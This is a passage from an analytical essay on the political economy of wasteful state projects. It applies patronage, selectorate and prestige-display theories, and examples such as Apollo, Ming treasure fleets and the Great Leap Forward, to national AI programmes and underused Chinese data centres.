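| 6 | Anyone | 0.5 | −4 | 4 |
| 20 | Anyone | 0.5 | 3 | 18 |

The last row shows how a loss-making project can crowd out a profitable one. The ruler would build the project that earns 20 if it were the only one available, but if he can afford just one, he picks the one that loses 4.

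The result depends heavily on the rents of office. If office were worth 100 instead of 200, the loss-making project would be worth −1.4 to the ruler, and he would not build it. Robinson and Torvik use this to explain waste in oil-exporting countries, where whoever governs controls the oil money. In Nigeria, for example, public capital spending rose from 3.6% of the non-mining economy in 1970 to 29.5% in 1976 but produced little growth. Oil income could also cause waste without any political calculation, if governments expected high prices to last.

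Voters who care about their incomes worsen the outcome in this model because projects sway them more easily. Most models of elections predict that such voters improve it.

### Rulers without real elections

Ghana and Zambia are the model's best examples, but they do not fit its assumption of a fair election well. Nkrumah made Ghana a one-party state in 1964, and soldiers overthrew him two years later. Zambia became a one-party state in the early 1970s.

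*A political economy theory of the soft budget constraint* (Robinson and Torvik, 2009) extended the argument to dictatorships. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects the government to cover its losses. In the new model, a ruler finances projects that he expects to bail out later, because his rivals would find it too costly to bail them out for his supporters. A ruler needs the support of half the population in a democracy, and a smaller share the less democratic the country is.

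On this account, a less democratic ruler is more likely to finance bad projects because he expects to hold office for longer, so a small improvement in his chances of keeping it is worth more to him. His supporters are also more confident that he will be there to bail them out. This complicates the link between insecurity and waste, since the worst projects may come from dictators who are fairly safe and want to stay that way. But if the ruler can finance only a limited number of projects and has to choose between good and bad ones, less democracy can make him either more or less likely to choose the bad ones.

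Successors' behavior offers a partial check on the model. After the 1966 coup, Ghana's new government decided to lay off nearly 40,000 redundant workers from state agencies, as the model predicts. But public employment soon returned to its old share, and the government that took over in 1972 planned to revive some of Nkrumah's abandoned enterprises. In the Dominican Republic, a new president stopped hundreds of a predecessor's projects, and the next president reportedly did the same to him. In Kenya, after Daniel arap Moi replaced Jomo Kenyatta, the share of road money going to Moi's base rose from 32% to 67% by 1986, while the share going to Kenyatta's fell from 44% to 16%. These cases show that supporters have reason to fear a change of ruler, but roads are useful, and the Kenyan figures do not show that anyone preferred projects that lost money.

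Selectorate theory addresses more directly whom a ruler has to pay. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs. In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a dictatorship it might be the officers or party members with enough rank to install or remove a leader.

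In one example, a leader has $1,000, which she could spend on a public good worth $20 to everyone. If she needs ten supporters, she can pay each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can pay each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. The two options are equal at 50 supporters, when each would receive $20. The larger the coalition a leader needs, the more she therefore tends to provide public services instead of favours.

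A rival can promise the leader's supporters more than the leader pays them. But once in power, the rival can choose his own coalition, and each of them has only a W/S chance of being in it, where W is the number of people he needs and S is the number he can choose from. If he needs ten people and can choose from 1,000, that chance is 1%. A supporter who defects therefore risks losing all later payments in exchange for one good one, so the leader can keep supporters loyal with fairly small payments. A speaker in a talk at the Harvard Growth Lab summed up the rule as paying the coalition just enough that its members are no better off defecting.

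The logic of selectorate theory applies to dictatorships more easily than Robinson and Torvik's, but it explains favouritism, not waste. Its leader can pay in cash, and her supporters trust her to keep paying because they are already in her coalition. Robinson and Torvik can rule out cash only because their models exclude reputation. The 2005 model ends after one election, and in the 2009 model people cannot reward a ruler for keeping past promises. Real rulers pay soldiers every month for decades, and a ruler with that record has less need to reward supporters with a loss-making factory.

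*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of applying selectorate theory to autocracies, questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts where formal rules for replacing a leader are missing or don't matter. The sizes of the two groups are also hard to measure, and nobody can count the people whose support a military ruler needs until some of them withdraw it.

Svolik's count of fallen dictators, most of whom lost power to regime insiders, is a further problem for the white-elephant model. An insider who takes over may come from the same region as the old ruler and have the same friends. He would then keep the old ruler's loss-making factory open, so its workers would have no reason to defend the old ruler against him. A payment can protect a dictator from his own circle only if it depends on him personally.

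### What an AI programme can hand out

In Robinson and Torvik's model, a data centre is a poor way to pay supporters because it takes many workers to build but few to run. A project helps its region by hiring people and pushing up wages. The gain grows with the square of the share of the workforce it hires, so a project that hires a tenth as many workers brings a hundredth of the gain.

A data centre that loses money overall may still be worth keeping open after a change of ruler. Most of the cost is in chips and buildings, which the old ruler has already paid for. If tenants pay more than the electricity and staff cost, the successor will keep the machines running even though they will never earn back their price. He can also sell the chips or rent them out, at least until newer ones make them obsolete. Supporters who benefit from the project therefore have little reason to fear a new ruler,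 unless the data centre depends on subsidised power that only the current one would provide.

The contracts, land, cheap electricity and state-company posts that come with an AI programme are better suited to rewarding supporters. A ruler can give them to named individuals and take them away. A successor can keep a profitable data centre open but replace its director, its landlord and the firm that guards it, so these people need the ruler to stay in power even if the project makes money. Robinson and Torvik's result that profitable projects win no loyalty assumes that the benefits are tied to a place. If a ruler can tie them to individuals instead, the project does not have to lose money to win their loyalty.

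Electricity is an especially valuable favour when AI companies are short of it. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary was helping to decide which AI company would receive government-controlled power at a federally owned site in Ohio. NVIDIA was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the campus. This shows how much a single official's decision can be worth, but not that politics influenced the choice.

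AI projects also make payments to supporters easier to disguise. Robinson and Torvik reject an older theory in which politicians get away with wasteful projects because voters think the projects may be useful. In Ghana and Zambia, studies had found in advance that they would not be. With AI, however, few voters or auditors can tell whether a national language model is worth its price, and honest experts disagree about future demand for computing. This uncertainty also makes patronage harder to prove, unless the government overruled a study that predicted the loss, as INDECO did with the batteries.

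A profitable data centre could also strengthen a ruler by bringing in money that doesn't depend on taxes. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) compares governments that rely on taxes with those that rely on oil or foreign aid. Public goods such as free speech and free assembly help people work productively, but they also help them organise a revolt. A government that depends on taxes can't cut these goods without losing revenue. In the paper's data, governments with oil or aid money tended to cut public goods when they faced revolutionary pressure, while the others expanded them and became more democratic. Selling computing abroad could have the same effect as oil, because it brings in money with few workers. No government yet earns enough from it to test the idea.

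State AI projects that serve as payments to supporters also raise spending more reliably than they improve AI capability. A contractor whose income depends on the ruler's favour has little reason to build a good model, and a director chosen for loyalty may not know how to.

### AI contracts and people close to power

The Belarusian technology company Synesis developed Kipod, a video platform that can search for a person by face. A subsidiary supplied it to the state's public-security monitoring system, which the interior ministry uses. The European Union sanctioned Synesis after the protests against the 2020 presidential election. According to a sanctions notice from the Government of Jersey, the company's technology made President Alexander Lukashenko's regime better able to repress civil society.

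Reports usually named three owners of Synesis. Euroradio's *EU-sanctioned Synesis linked with Aleksin and Presidential Administration* found that Alyaksei Aleksin, a businessman close to Lukashenko, and his wife owned just over 25%, mostly through an oil company. The couple's firm also held 75% of a Synesis company that tracked trucks crossing the country, and another Synesis project developed software for a lottery whose operator belonged to the president's administration. Aleksin had risen in the oil trade after EU sanctions hit another Lukashenko associate in 2012 and that associate's European business passed to him.

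Synesis, an AI supplier to the security services, had Aleksin, a member of Lukashenko's circle, among its owners, and the state paid for its system by subscription. The payments also depended on Lukashenko. Biometric Update's *UK High Court rejects delisting Synesis without considering corporate changes* reports the company's account that he later replaced its subsidiary as the system's operator with the state-owned firm Beltelecom. Aleksin gave up his share just after Britain sanctioned the company, according to Mondaq (2023).

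But the case does not show that patronage caused the purchase. A government facing mass protests had good reason to want face recognition whoever owned the supplier, and three-quarters of Synesis belonged to other people. Aleksin also had oil, tobacco kiosks and other businesses, so his loyalty hardly depended on software. Nothing suggests that Kipod was a loss-making project. The government seems to have paid a supporter and gained a means of control through the same contract, and outsiders cannot say which mattered more.

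Albania's case arose under an elected government, and prosecutors are still pursuing it. In 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted a chatbot called Diella to cabinet minister and said it would eventually help judge public tenders. According to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The Tirana Times also reports allegations that rival bidders faced threats and violence.

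However, the Albanian Daily News reports that the 12 tenders under investigation mainly concerned the maintenance of government servers. The case is therefore about information technology at an agency that also has an AI project. It may also be ordinary corruption. Kickbacks add to regime security only if the money secures the support of people who could bring the government down, and the charges described so far do not establish that it did.

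Elected governments can also favour connected suppliers of biometric technology. *Trump-Tied Lobbyists' Clients Keep Winning No-Bid ICE Contracts*, an investigation by the American watchdog POGO, describes a no-bid contract worth up to $10 million for an iris-scanning system for US immigration enforcement. The government awarded it to a client of lobbyists with ties to President Trump. This may not have been a payment for political support. A no-bid contract is legal if only one company can supply what the agency needs, and lobbyists sell access to many clients who cannot keep a president in office.

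Documented cases may be rare partly because governments hide the records. ACQJ's *SPAK also at AKSHI* notes that the Albanian agency's contracts were confidential for years, and the Belarusian link came to light through ownership records. Still, some of the larger disclosed contracts went to foreign companies, which suggests they were not payments to insiders. MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reports that an Egyptian and an Indian company won the contract for a data centre for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. In Algeria, Chinese firms won a $290 million contract for a national disaster-recovery data centre, according to MEED's *Chinese firms win $290m Algeria data centre deal* (2026).

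Foreign builders have no say in who rules Algeria or Saudi Arabia, so paying them does not win a ruler supporters. Local agents, landowners and subcontractors could still take a share that the main contractor's name would not reveal. But a ruler who mainly wanted to pay his own circle would probably have started by giving them the main contract.

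## Projects built to be seen

A project that foreign contractors build brings a ruler's supporters little money, but it can still help keep the ruler in power if people see it. A large, expensive project suggests that the government is rich, competent and likely to last. Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) compares this kind of spending to buying Veblen goods, which people want more when the price rises because the high price impresses others. Gilady's examples include flashy space programmes, weapons that a country cannot maintain, and a fighter plane that lost customers because it was cheap.

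An expensive project is better evidence of wealth than a government's word, because a poor government can't easily build one. It is still weak evidence when a ruler faces no critical press, since he can borrow the money or take it from clinics. In the 1980s Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, built a copy of Saint Peter's Basilica in his home town and made it 30 metres taller. The political scientists Haakon Gjerløw and Carl Henrik Knutsen, writing in Good Authority, mention some estimates that the church doubled the national debt, so building it showed that he could get hold of money but not that the country had any to spare.

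### Citizens, insiders and foreign governments

Most citizens cannot check a government's accounts, so they judge it by what they can see or use. Post-Soviet rulers rely heavily on the claim that they perform well, and an impressive project supports that claim. It may also discourage protest if people conclude that a government capable of building it will be hard to remove. But people may instead ask why the money wasn't spent on their children's schools.

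Ministers and generals know roughly what is in the treasury, so they learn little about the country's wealth from a tower. But their posts depend on whether the ruler will still be in office in five years, which they have to guess, so they watch each other for signs of doubt. If the whole elite attends the opening of a ten-year project, each member can see that the others are staying with the ruler. For this purpose, who attends matters more than how much the project costs. Insiders remove most of the dictators who fall, so they may be the most important audience, but they are also the hardest to study.

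Foreign governments have engineers and intelligence services that can inspect a project more closely. A ruler may want to deter these governments, borrow from them or gain their protection. Respect from abroad can also impress citizens, as Kazakhstan's government may have hoped when it announced a talk by NVIDIA's chief executive.

### Skyscrapers since 1900

Skyscrapers are among the few prestige projects similar enough to compare across countries, and a public register records their features. In *Leaders, Private Interests, and Socially Wasteful Projects*, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2019) used this register to study 4,704 buildings taller than 150 metres, built since 1900 in more than 150 countries. They excluded industrial chimneys and telecommunications towers.

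Countries built more skyscrapers after becoming more autocratic. This finding comes from comparing each country with itself at other times, so a lasting national taste for towers cannot explain it. Income, oil revenue and population do not explain it either. The best-known estimate of the effect's size comes from an earlier version of the work, *Autocrats and Skyscrapers* (Gjerlow and Knutsen, 2017). Quartz's *Autocrats are more likely to build giant skyscrapers* reports this estimate as 1.6 more skyscrapers a year in a harsh autocracy than in a high-scoring democracy.

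An effect of 1.6 extra skyscrapers a year is large, because 4,704 buildings over more than a century and 150 countries average well under one per country per year. However, the estimate compares the two ends of the scale, and few countries ever move from one to the other. The Week's *Towering ambition* puts the effect at about 150 metres of extra high-rise a year. This must be a different estimate, because 1.6 skyscrapers would total at least 240 metres.

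More skyscrapers do not necessarily mean more waste, so Gjerløw and Knutsen also looked at the conditions under which countries build them. In democracies, the number of skyscrapers closely follows income and the growth of cities, as expected if developers build them because land is scarce. Rural autocracies build about as many as urban ones.

Skyscrapers in autocracies also have more unoccupied height, measured from the highest occupied floor to the top. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is 828 metres tall, and the top 244 metres are unusable. The economist Jason Barr (2019) doubts that spires are the right measure. In his view, the number of usable floors beyond what society needs matters more economically. An empty spire may cost little, but forty floors of unlet offices are expensive and count as occupied height. The pattern in rural countries is therefore better evidence of waste than the spires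 are.

Part of the difference between regimes comes from the media. Leaders build fewer skyscrapers where journalists can report on wasteful spending, but Gjerløw and Knutsen found no sign that a stronger legislature had the same effect. This suggests that AI programmes will face less restraint, because their costs are harder for a journalist to check than those of a half-empty tower.

The study provides less evidence about why rulers build. Gjerløw and Knutsen examined a hundred randomly chosen skyscrapers and found politicians involved more often in autocracies, but a politician may get involved to reward a builder as well as to impress the public. Gjerløw told The Week that leaders might just think the building is cool. Part of the gap in how many towers autocracies and democracies build could also exist because people who can vote often oppose tall buildings near their homes, which would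 reduce the number of useful towers as well as useless ones.

The evidence on skyscrapers applies only partly to AI. The data cover finished skyscrapers, which a whole city can see. A data centre is a low building that few people will ever visit, so the display is mostly the announcement, which costs far less than the building. Idle chips are also easier to hide than empty offices, and no register lists idle AI projects. The study gives some reason to think that autocracies overspend on conspicuous AI, but no basis for estimating by how much.

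### The emperor's fleets and the Moon

Democracies build for prestige too. Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb. Musgrave and Nexon (2018) argue in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* that leaders pay for projects like this when an important audience begins to doubt their right to lead. Leaders fund whatever that audience sees as a mark of leadership, even if it has little military or economic value, and gain what Musgrave and Nexon call "symbolic capital".

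President John F. Kennedy had reason to think that foreigners doubted the United States. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. That October, the U.S. Information Agency reported polls in Western Europe on who was ahead. In Britain, 78% said the Soviets and 7% said the Americans. In France, the figures were 80% and 2%.

Kennedy's advisers looked for a contest that the United States could win. The Soviets had a more powerful rocket, which gave them an advantage in any easy mission. But a Moon landing would need a new, much larger rocket, and American industry was better placed to build it. Kennedy asked about cheaper options, including a laboratory in space and a robot on the Moon. NASA told him that only a crewed landing offered a sure chance of beating the Soviets.

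In a memorandum on Apollo, NASA's head and the defence secretary recommended missions "aimed mainly at national prestige" and accepted that their value by ordinary standards might be marginal. In a meeting he taped in November 1962, Kennedy said, "I'm not that interested in space", and called beating the Soviets the only justification for spending so much so fast. Military needs explain little of the cost, because Apollo's rockets were far more powerful than any weapon required.

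Apollo is a better example of display than of regime security. Kennedy thought Eisenhower had lost support at home by responding mildly to the Sputnik satellite, so votes played some part. But most of what Musgrave and Nexon quote concerns America's position among its allies and in newly independent countries. The governments at risk were often foreign. Kennedy's administration worried, for example, that left-wing votes might turn Italy neutral.

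Their other case, the treasure fleets of Ming China, is closer to regime security. The Yongle emperor overthrew his nephew in a civil war that ended in 1402, and almost certainly had him killed. Mass executions did not end doubts about his legitimacy. From 1405 he sent huge fleets around the Indian Ocean to persuade foreign rulers to acknowledge him as their superior, and as many as 48 states did so. The first fleet carried about 26,000 soldiers and officers. The fleets also brought back giraffes, which the court declared to be *qilin*, mythical animals said to appear under a great ruler.

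Trade cannot explain the cost of the Yongle emperor's fleets, and the main military threat came from nomads to the north, against whom ships were useless. His son, who inherited the throne legitimately, cancelled the voyages. One more fleet sailed under the next emperor, perhaps only to take foreign envoys home. This timing is consistent with the idea that the Yongle emperor sent the fleets because he had usurped the throne and needed others to see his power. The evidence for his motives is circumstantial, since the Ming court's records of the voyages have not survived.

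In both cases, the spending ended after the doubt had passed. Analysts can use this timing to tell display from patronage. A prestige project should shrink once the audience is convinced or stops caring, whereas supporters expect payment for as long as the ruler needs them. If a government's position becomes secure and the money for its AI programme keeps going to the same firms, patronage is the better explanation. The government was probably spending for show if the programme shrinks as a rival's success drops out of the news.

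The Apollo records also include the only direct evidence here that display changes opinions. In 1959, two years after Sputnik, American officials found that many Indians had come to see the Soviet Union as the world's scientific leader. This doesn't show that anyone changed sides in the Cold War. There is no comparable evidence of how display affects the ruler's own generals.

### Russia's case for its own models

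Russia's government presents AI as a matter of national power and survival. President Vladimir Putin told a government meeting on April 10, 2026, that Russia could guarantee its security and defence only with its own language models, the state news agency TASS reported in *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. He wanted the models to be competitive worldwide and to have a "maximal level of sovereignty", with Russian companies carrying out every stage of development.

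In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) finds three recurring themes in Putin's public statements: AI as a tool of power and domination, Western AI as a cultural threat, and AI as a guarantee of an efficient state. Asmolov argues that this rhetoric extends the logic of the nuclear rivalry to AI and leaves little room for ethics or rights. He also sees the rhetoric as a message to other countries. Soviet strategists used the term "reflexive control" for shaping how opponents see a situation so that they choose what suits you. If other governments come to treat AI as a question of sovereignty, they may adopt rules that Moscow prefers. Asmolov accepts that many poorer countries have legitimate worries of their own about foreign AI. It is also impossible to tell from a speech which governments it has influenced.

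The cultural theme is the most relevant to regime security. According to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*, Putin said in November 2025 that models could influence people's worldviews and shape the "semantic space of entire countries". *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he wanted a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models. A year later, he argued that AI had to be sovereign because of the values developers train it on, according to Infox.ru's *Без технологий ИИ скоро жить станет невозможно* (2026). He also proposed extending Russia's national AI strategy to 2036.

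A government that fears what its citizens might read has good reason to want them to use a domestic chatbot. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026), published in the same month as Putin's April meeting, described a campaign against anything online that the government did not control. The authorities were blocking the messaging app Telegram and fighting VPNs, which help users get around such blocks. They had also shut down mobile internet in the capital for three weeks. A national model might therefore be useful as a tool of control even if it impressed nobody. But a country at war also has ordinary reasons not to depend on software from states that support its enemy. Putin's statements fit both motives, and officials of all kinds exaggerate threats when they want funding.

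The display is easier to see at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. In 2025, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, Putin toured an exhibition there before his speech. He saw what the organisers called the first Russian humanoid robot, assistants based on Sberbank's GigaChat model, and Alice AI from the technology company Yandex. Television viewers could see the robot, and other executives could see which companies' products the president stopped to admire, with a deputy head of his administration beside him.

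The conference also sought attention abroad. A Qatari newspaper, The Peninsula, carried a sponsored article about Putin's session that mentioned his thanks to Sberbank. In July 2026 the AI Alliance (2026), a Russian industry group, said a stand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference would show Russia's "sovereign" language models to the world and help find partners. Companies everywhere pay for stands and advertisements, so these are weak evidence of a political motive. The evidence would be stronger if the government kept paying for them after years without customers.

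### What a national model is good for

A language model that works well in the national language is useful whoever governs. In *The myth of AI independence*, Snow lists the usual arguments for building AI at home. Foreign models may not reflect local languages and values, and hospitals may not want patients' records in foreign systems. Companies and researchers in small countries also complain that they are "always at the back of the line" for computing power. South Korea's objection to GPT-4's description of the Dokdo islands shows that a democracy can care as much as an autocracy about how foreign models describe its country.

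A national model may provide little independence, since NVIDIA sells roughly 90% of AI chips and its only serious rival is also American. Snow adds that Amazon and Microsoft could provide the same computing capacity for less than governments spend building it themselves. A government that builds its own anyway may be buying a Veblen good, which is valued for the status its high price confers. But governments also have a legal reason to pay more. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities obtain data that American companies hold anywhere, and Microsoft could not promise French legislators that French citizens' data would stay out of those authorities' reach.

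Snow finds that countries with real digital independence trained their own experts, adopted open standards and kept the ability to change suppliers. None of these measures would impress people at an opening ceremony. A government that mainly wanted a symbol could therefore stop at the launch, but one that wanted a useful model would spend much of the budget on staff, collecting good texts in the language and testing the model against foreign ones. It would also publish how many schools and offices were still using the model a year after the launch.

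Some symbols cost even less. Albania's prime minister gave a chatbot the title of cabinet minister, and any president can create an AI ministry by decree. By Gilady's reasoning, such gestures should impress few people, because a poor country can afford them as easily as a rich one. A new ministry may still be useful, because it shows officials and companies what the president cares about, and because somebody has to coordinate electricity, chips and the training of engineers.

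Kazakhstan has a ministry, an official "AI Month" and a very large building project, Data Center Valley. The project's first facility is to have about a twentieth of the power planned for the whole site. Record-size plans, including those of the Gulf monarchies, attract attention years before anyone can check them. A large planned capacity may also have a commercial purpose, since companies choosing a site want to know they will have room to grow. The figure would look more like display if officials kept quoting it at summits after the tenants had failed to come.

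### Whether display needs a frontier model

At the meeting in 1962, Kennedy mentioned an instrument at Stanford that was costing $125 million and had reportedly made the United States the world leader in its field, but he could not remember what it was. When someone told him it was a linear accelerator, he replied, "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" The United States had a real scientific lead, but it was useless for display. A frontier model can have the same problem, because its advantage over last year's model may consist of better scores on tests that most voters have never heard of.

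For a domestic audience, a much weaker model is often enough. A government can take a freely downloadable foreign model, train it further on local texts and give it a national name. Putin has noted that developers often use such open solutions. But he has demanded that Russian companies carry out the full cycle of development, which is more than a televised display would require. This suggests that he also wants control, or wants foreigners to believe he has it.

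A weak national assistant is risky for a ruler if people can compare it with better ones. Anyone with a phone can ask it and an American or Chinese assistant the same question, and its answer may be much worse. The ruler can respond by improving the model or by blocking its competitors. Blocking is cheaper, and a government that already censors the internet has the means to do it. Building AI for display could therefore leave people with less access to AI, even as the government spends more on it.

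Insiders need even less from the model because they want to know whether the ruler can still raise money and attract important guests. A rented NVIDIA cluster shows this about as well as a new discovery. Rival powers are harder to convince because they can test a model or study its published results. Kennedy complained that Americans had been claiming to lead in space for years and "nobody believes it". He needed an achievement that even the Soviets could not dispute, and NASA's advice led him to the most difficult option on the list.

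Few governments are in that position. A small state can instead look for a contest it can win, as Kennedy's advisers did, and AI offers many. It can aim for the first model in its language, the largest campus in its region or the first AI minister anywhere. The desire for display will then mostly produce buildings, adapted models and conferences. It might help advance the frontier only in the largest states, and that is part of the international race. Display is also a poor explanation for secret projects. A state that trains a powerful model in secret probably wants it for defence or for control at home.

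## Planning from the top and false reporting

A ruler who builds a loss-making factory to reward supporters, or a tower to impress the public, knows roughly what the money buys. Other leaders have wrecked large projects that they sincerely expected to work. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes many such failures. If his explanation is right, a government can spend heavily on a useless AI programme even when everyone at the top believes in it.

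### What a government can see

Scott starts from the problem that a government cannot observe its people directly, so it works from statistics, maps and categories. He calls the degree to which officials can see, count and classify what they govern "legibility". States have often changed society to make it more legible. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) gives the examples of governments imposing surnames so that they could tax individuals, and of Paris being rebuilt with streets that were easier to control.

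Counting people does little harm by itself, and no modern state could pay pensions without it. Scott argues that the disasters happen when the people in charge also have a high modernist faith in experts and central plans, and the state is strong enough to impose those plans on a society too weak to resist.

Such a plan leaves out what Scott calls *metis*, the knowledge people gain from long practice at similar but never identical tasks. A farmer's sense of his own soil and weather is an example. Experts work with *techne*, knowledge they can write down as exact rules and apply in any district, but the farmer may know why those rules will fail in his district.

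One of Scott's main cases is Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted to bring them schools, clinics and clean water, and he had earlier said that nobody should be forced to move. But his officials had resettlement targets, and some burned down houses to meet them. They put many of the villages along roads, which was convenient for visiting officials but left farmers miles from their fields. Harvests fell, partly because of drought, and the country had to import food.

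In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes Scott's planners as "starry-eyed" about planning, an enthusiasm many of them picked up second-hand from the Soviet Union. They differed from the Zambian officials who built a battery factory after learning from a study that it would lose money. Planners who believe in a scheme want it to work and should change it when it fails, if somebody tells them it is failing. Fear for the regime matters most here because a government that treats disagreement as disloyalty will hear very little of it.

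### How false harvests became real quotas

The deadliest example is the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to raise China's farm and industrial output rapidly. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed about 30 million people, or 5% of the population. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) traces part of the death toll to a purge that came just before it.

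In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party, received far more than he had expected and turned on the critics. The party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sent many to labour camps. In 83 counties whose official histories give the details, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average. Criticising the state's grain purchases was a main reason people were given the label.

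The officials who had kept their jobs then received the order to leap forward. They competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites", and the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, celebrated the records in hundreds of articles. Together, the false reports overstated the national grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

These lies cost lives because the state set its grain quotas by them. Beijing told local officials to collect 80 to 90% of the surplus. Suppose that a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 75 to feed itself, and that the state takes 85% of whatever the village seems to have left over:

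quota = 0.85 × (reported harvest − 75)

If the local official reports the true harvest of 100 tonnes, the state takes about 21 tonnes and the village keeps 79. If he reports 120 tonnes, the state takes 38, and the village keeps 62 and goes hungry. If he exaggerates by as much as the national figures did in 1958, the state's quota is 96 tonnes, which leaves the village four. Officials could not have collected that large a share from the whole country, but between 1957 and 1959 the state's take rose by 40% while the harvest fell by 13%. When farmers could not deliver, officials accused them of hoarding and ransacked their homes, because anyone who had reported a record harvest could hardly admit that the grain had never existed.

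He and Wu tested whether fear drove the exaggeration by comparing about 1,400 counties before and during the Leap. The average county had purged 180 people. Counties with heavy and light purges had followed similar trends until the Leap. During the Leap, officials in more heavily purged counties exaggerated more and took more grain. He and Wu counted a county as over-extracted if farmers kept less than 165 kilograms per person a year, barely enough to prevent hunger. An increase from 55 purge victims to 226, the 25th and 75th percentiles, raised the chance of over-extraction by 11 percentage points and the yearly death rate from about 26 to 28 per thousand people.

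He and Wu found no relation between the purge and the recorded characteristics of county party secretaries, which counts against the explanation that zealous county leaders both purged more people and demanded more from farmers. They also found more purge victims, and more famine deaths, in counties that the Communists had happened to capture slightly later in the civil war. The paper is still a draft, and the effect is fairly small. The result helps explain why some counties suffered more than others, but it explains less about why the whole country starved, because every county had the same national leader and the same campaign.

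Officials may also have exaggerated because they hoped for promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by the rank of their leaders. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee had more to gain than full members, because full membership brought much greater power and privilege. The provinces they governed had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, which was associated with about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They estimated that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

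These numbers are no longer reliable enough to use. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung, who co-wrote the article, had already retested the idea with a different method in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014). He looked at leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership and found a gap in grain procurement three times as large as the average gap between the two groups. This supports the original argument, but the same result from an independent researcher would be stronger evidence. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, doubt more generally that Chinese officials rise by performing well, because their superiors also need them to be loyal. On this view, a record harvest could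 still help an official's career by showing enthusiasm for Mao's plan.

Mao probably believed in much of it. In *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, An, Li and Yang blame a failure of central planning. The government expected collective farms to be so productive that it moved huge resources from agriculture into industry, which makes little sense as a cynical scheme. But according to He and Wu, Mao also needed the false reports to silence colleagues who thought the plan was rash. A leader who has staked his authority on a plan may welcome good news about it both because he believes in the plan and because the news protects his authority, and he may not be able to tell these reasons apart. Regime security helps to explain why so few people were left who would tell Mao that there was less grain, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to increase production.

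### Computing centres without customers

More recently, local officials in China have competed to build data centres. In 2022 Beijing launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, which aimed to put them in the country's west, where energy is cheap. After ChatGPT appeared late that year, the central government also encouraged local officials to build "smart computing centres" for AI. By 2024 companies and local governments had announced more than 500 and finished at least 150, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Reuters (2025) reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

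Many of the centres were underused. Four of Reuters' sources put their use at around 20 to 30%. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering real demand because they expected state bodies to be the customers. *中国AI算力建设面临有效供给不足与部分智算中心低利用率并存矛盾* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, similarly describes local governments that built first to secure their quotas and looked for customers afterwards. One centre in a western city had equipment in fewer than half of its racks, used less than 30% of what it had installed, and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

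Politics was only one cause. Most centres planned to rent out chips for training models, and demand collapsed when smaller companies gave up on training their own. Running finished models often requires computers close to users, but many of the new sites were remote. Many private investors also misjudged the market. According to AIwire, others wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans.

This differs somewhat from the false reporting of 1958, because the buildings and chips existed and a province that reported them was telling the truth. But capacity, though easy to count, is weak evidence of demand. Use would be a better target, though officials could manipulate that too. The Huxiu analysis lists five ways to measure it, including the share of racks with equipment in them, how heavily the chips are used and how much of the computing earns money. A centre could seem nearly full by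 one of these measures and nearly idle by another. The often-repeated estimate that 80% of China's data centres may be idle combines AI centres with ordinary ones, so it isn't reliable for either.

### Beijing steps in

Bad news about data centres reached the top much faster than bad news about grain had. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that by October 2024 a group affiliated with the state planning agency had found that privately held servers were using less than 5% of their processors' capacity. Early in 2025 the agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, began a nationwide assessment. It tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new projects would need a purchase agreement for their computing power and a minimum rate of use. Local governments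 also had doubts. Reuters counted 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

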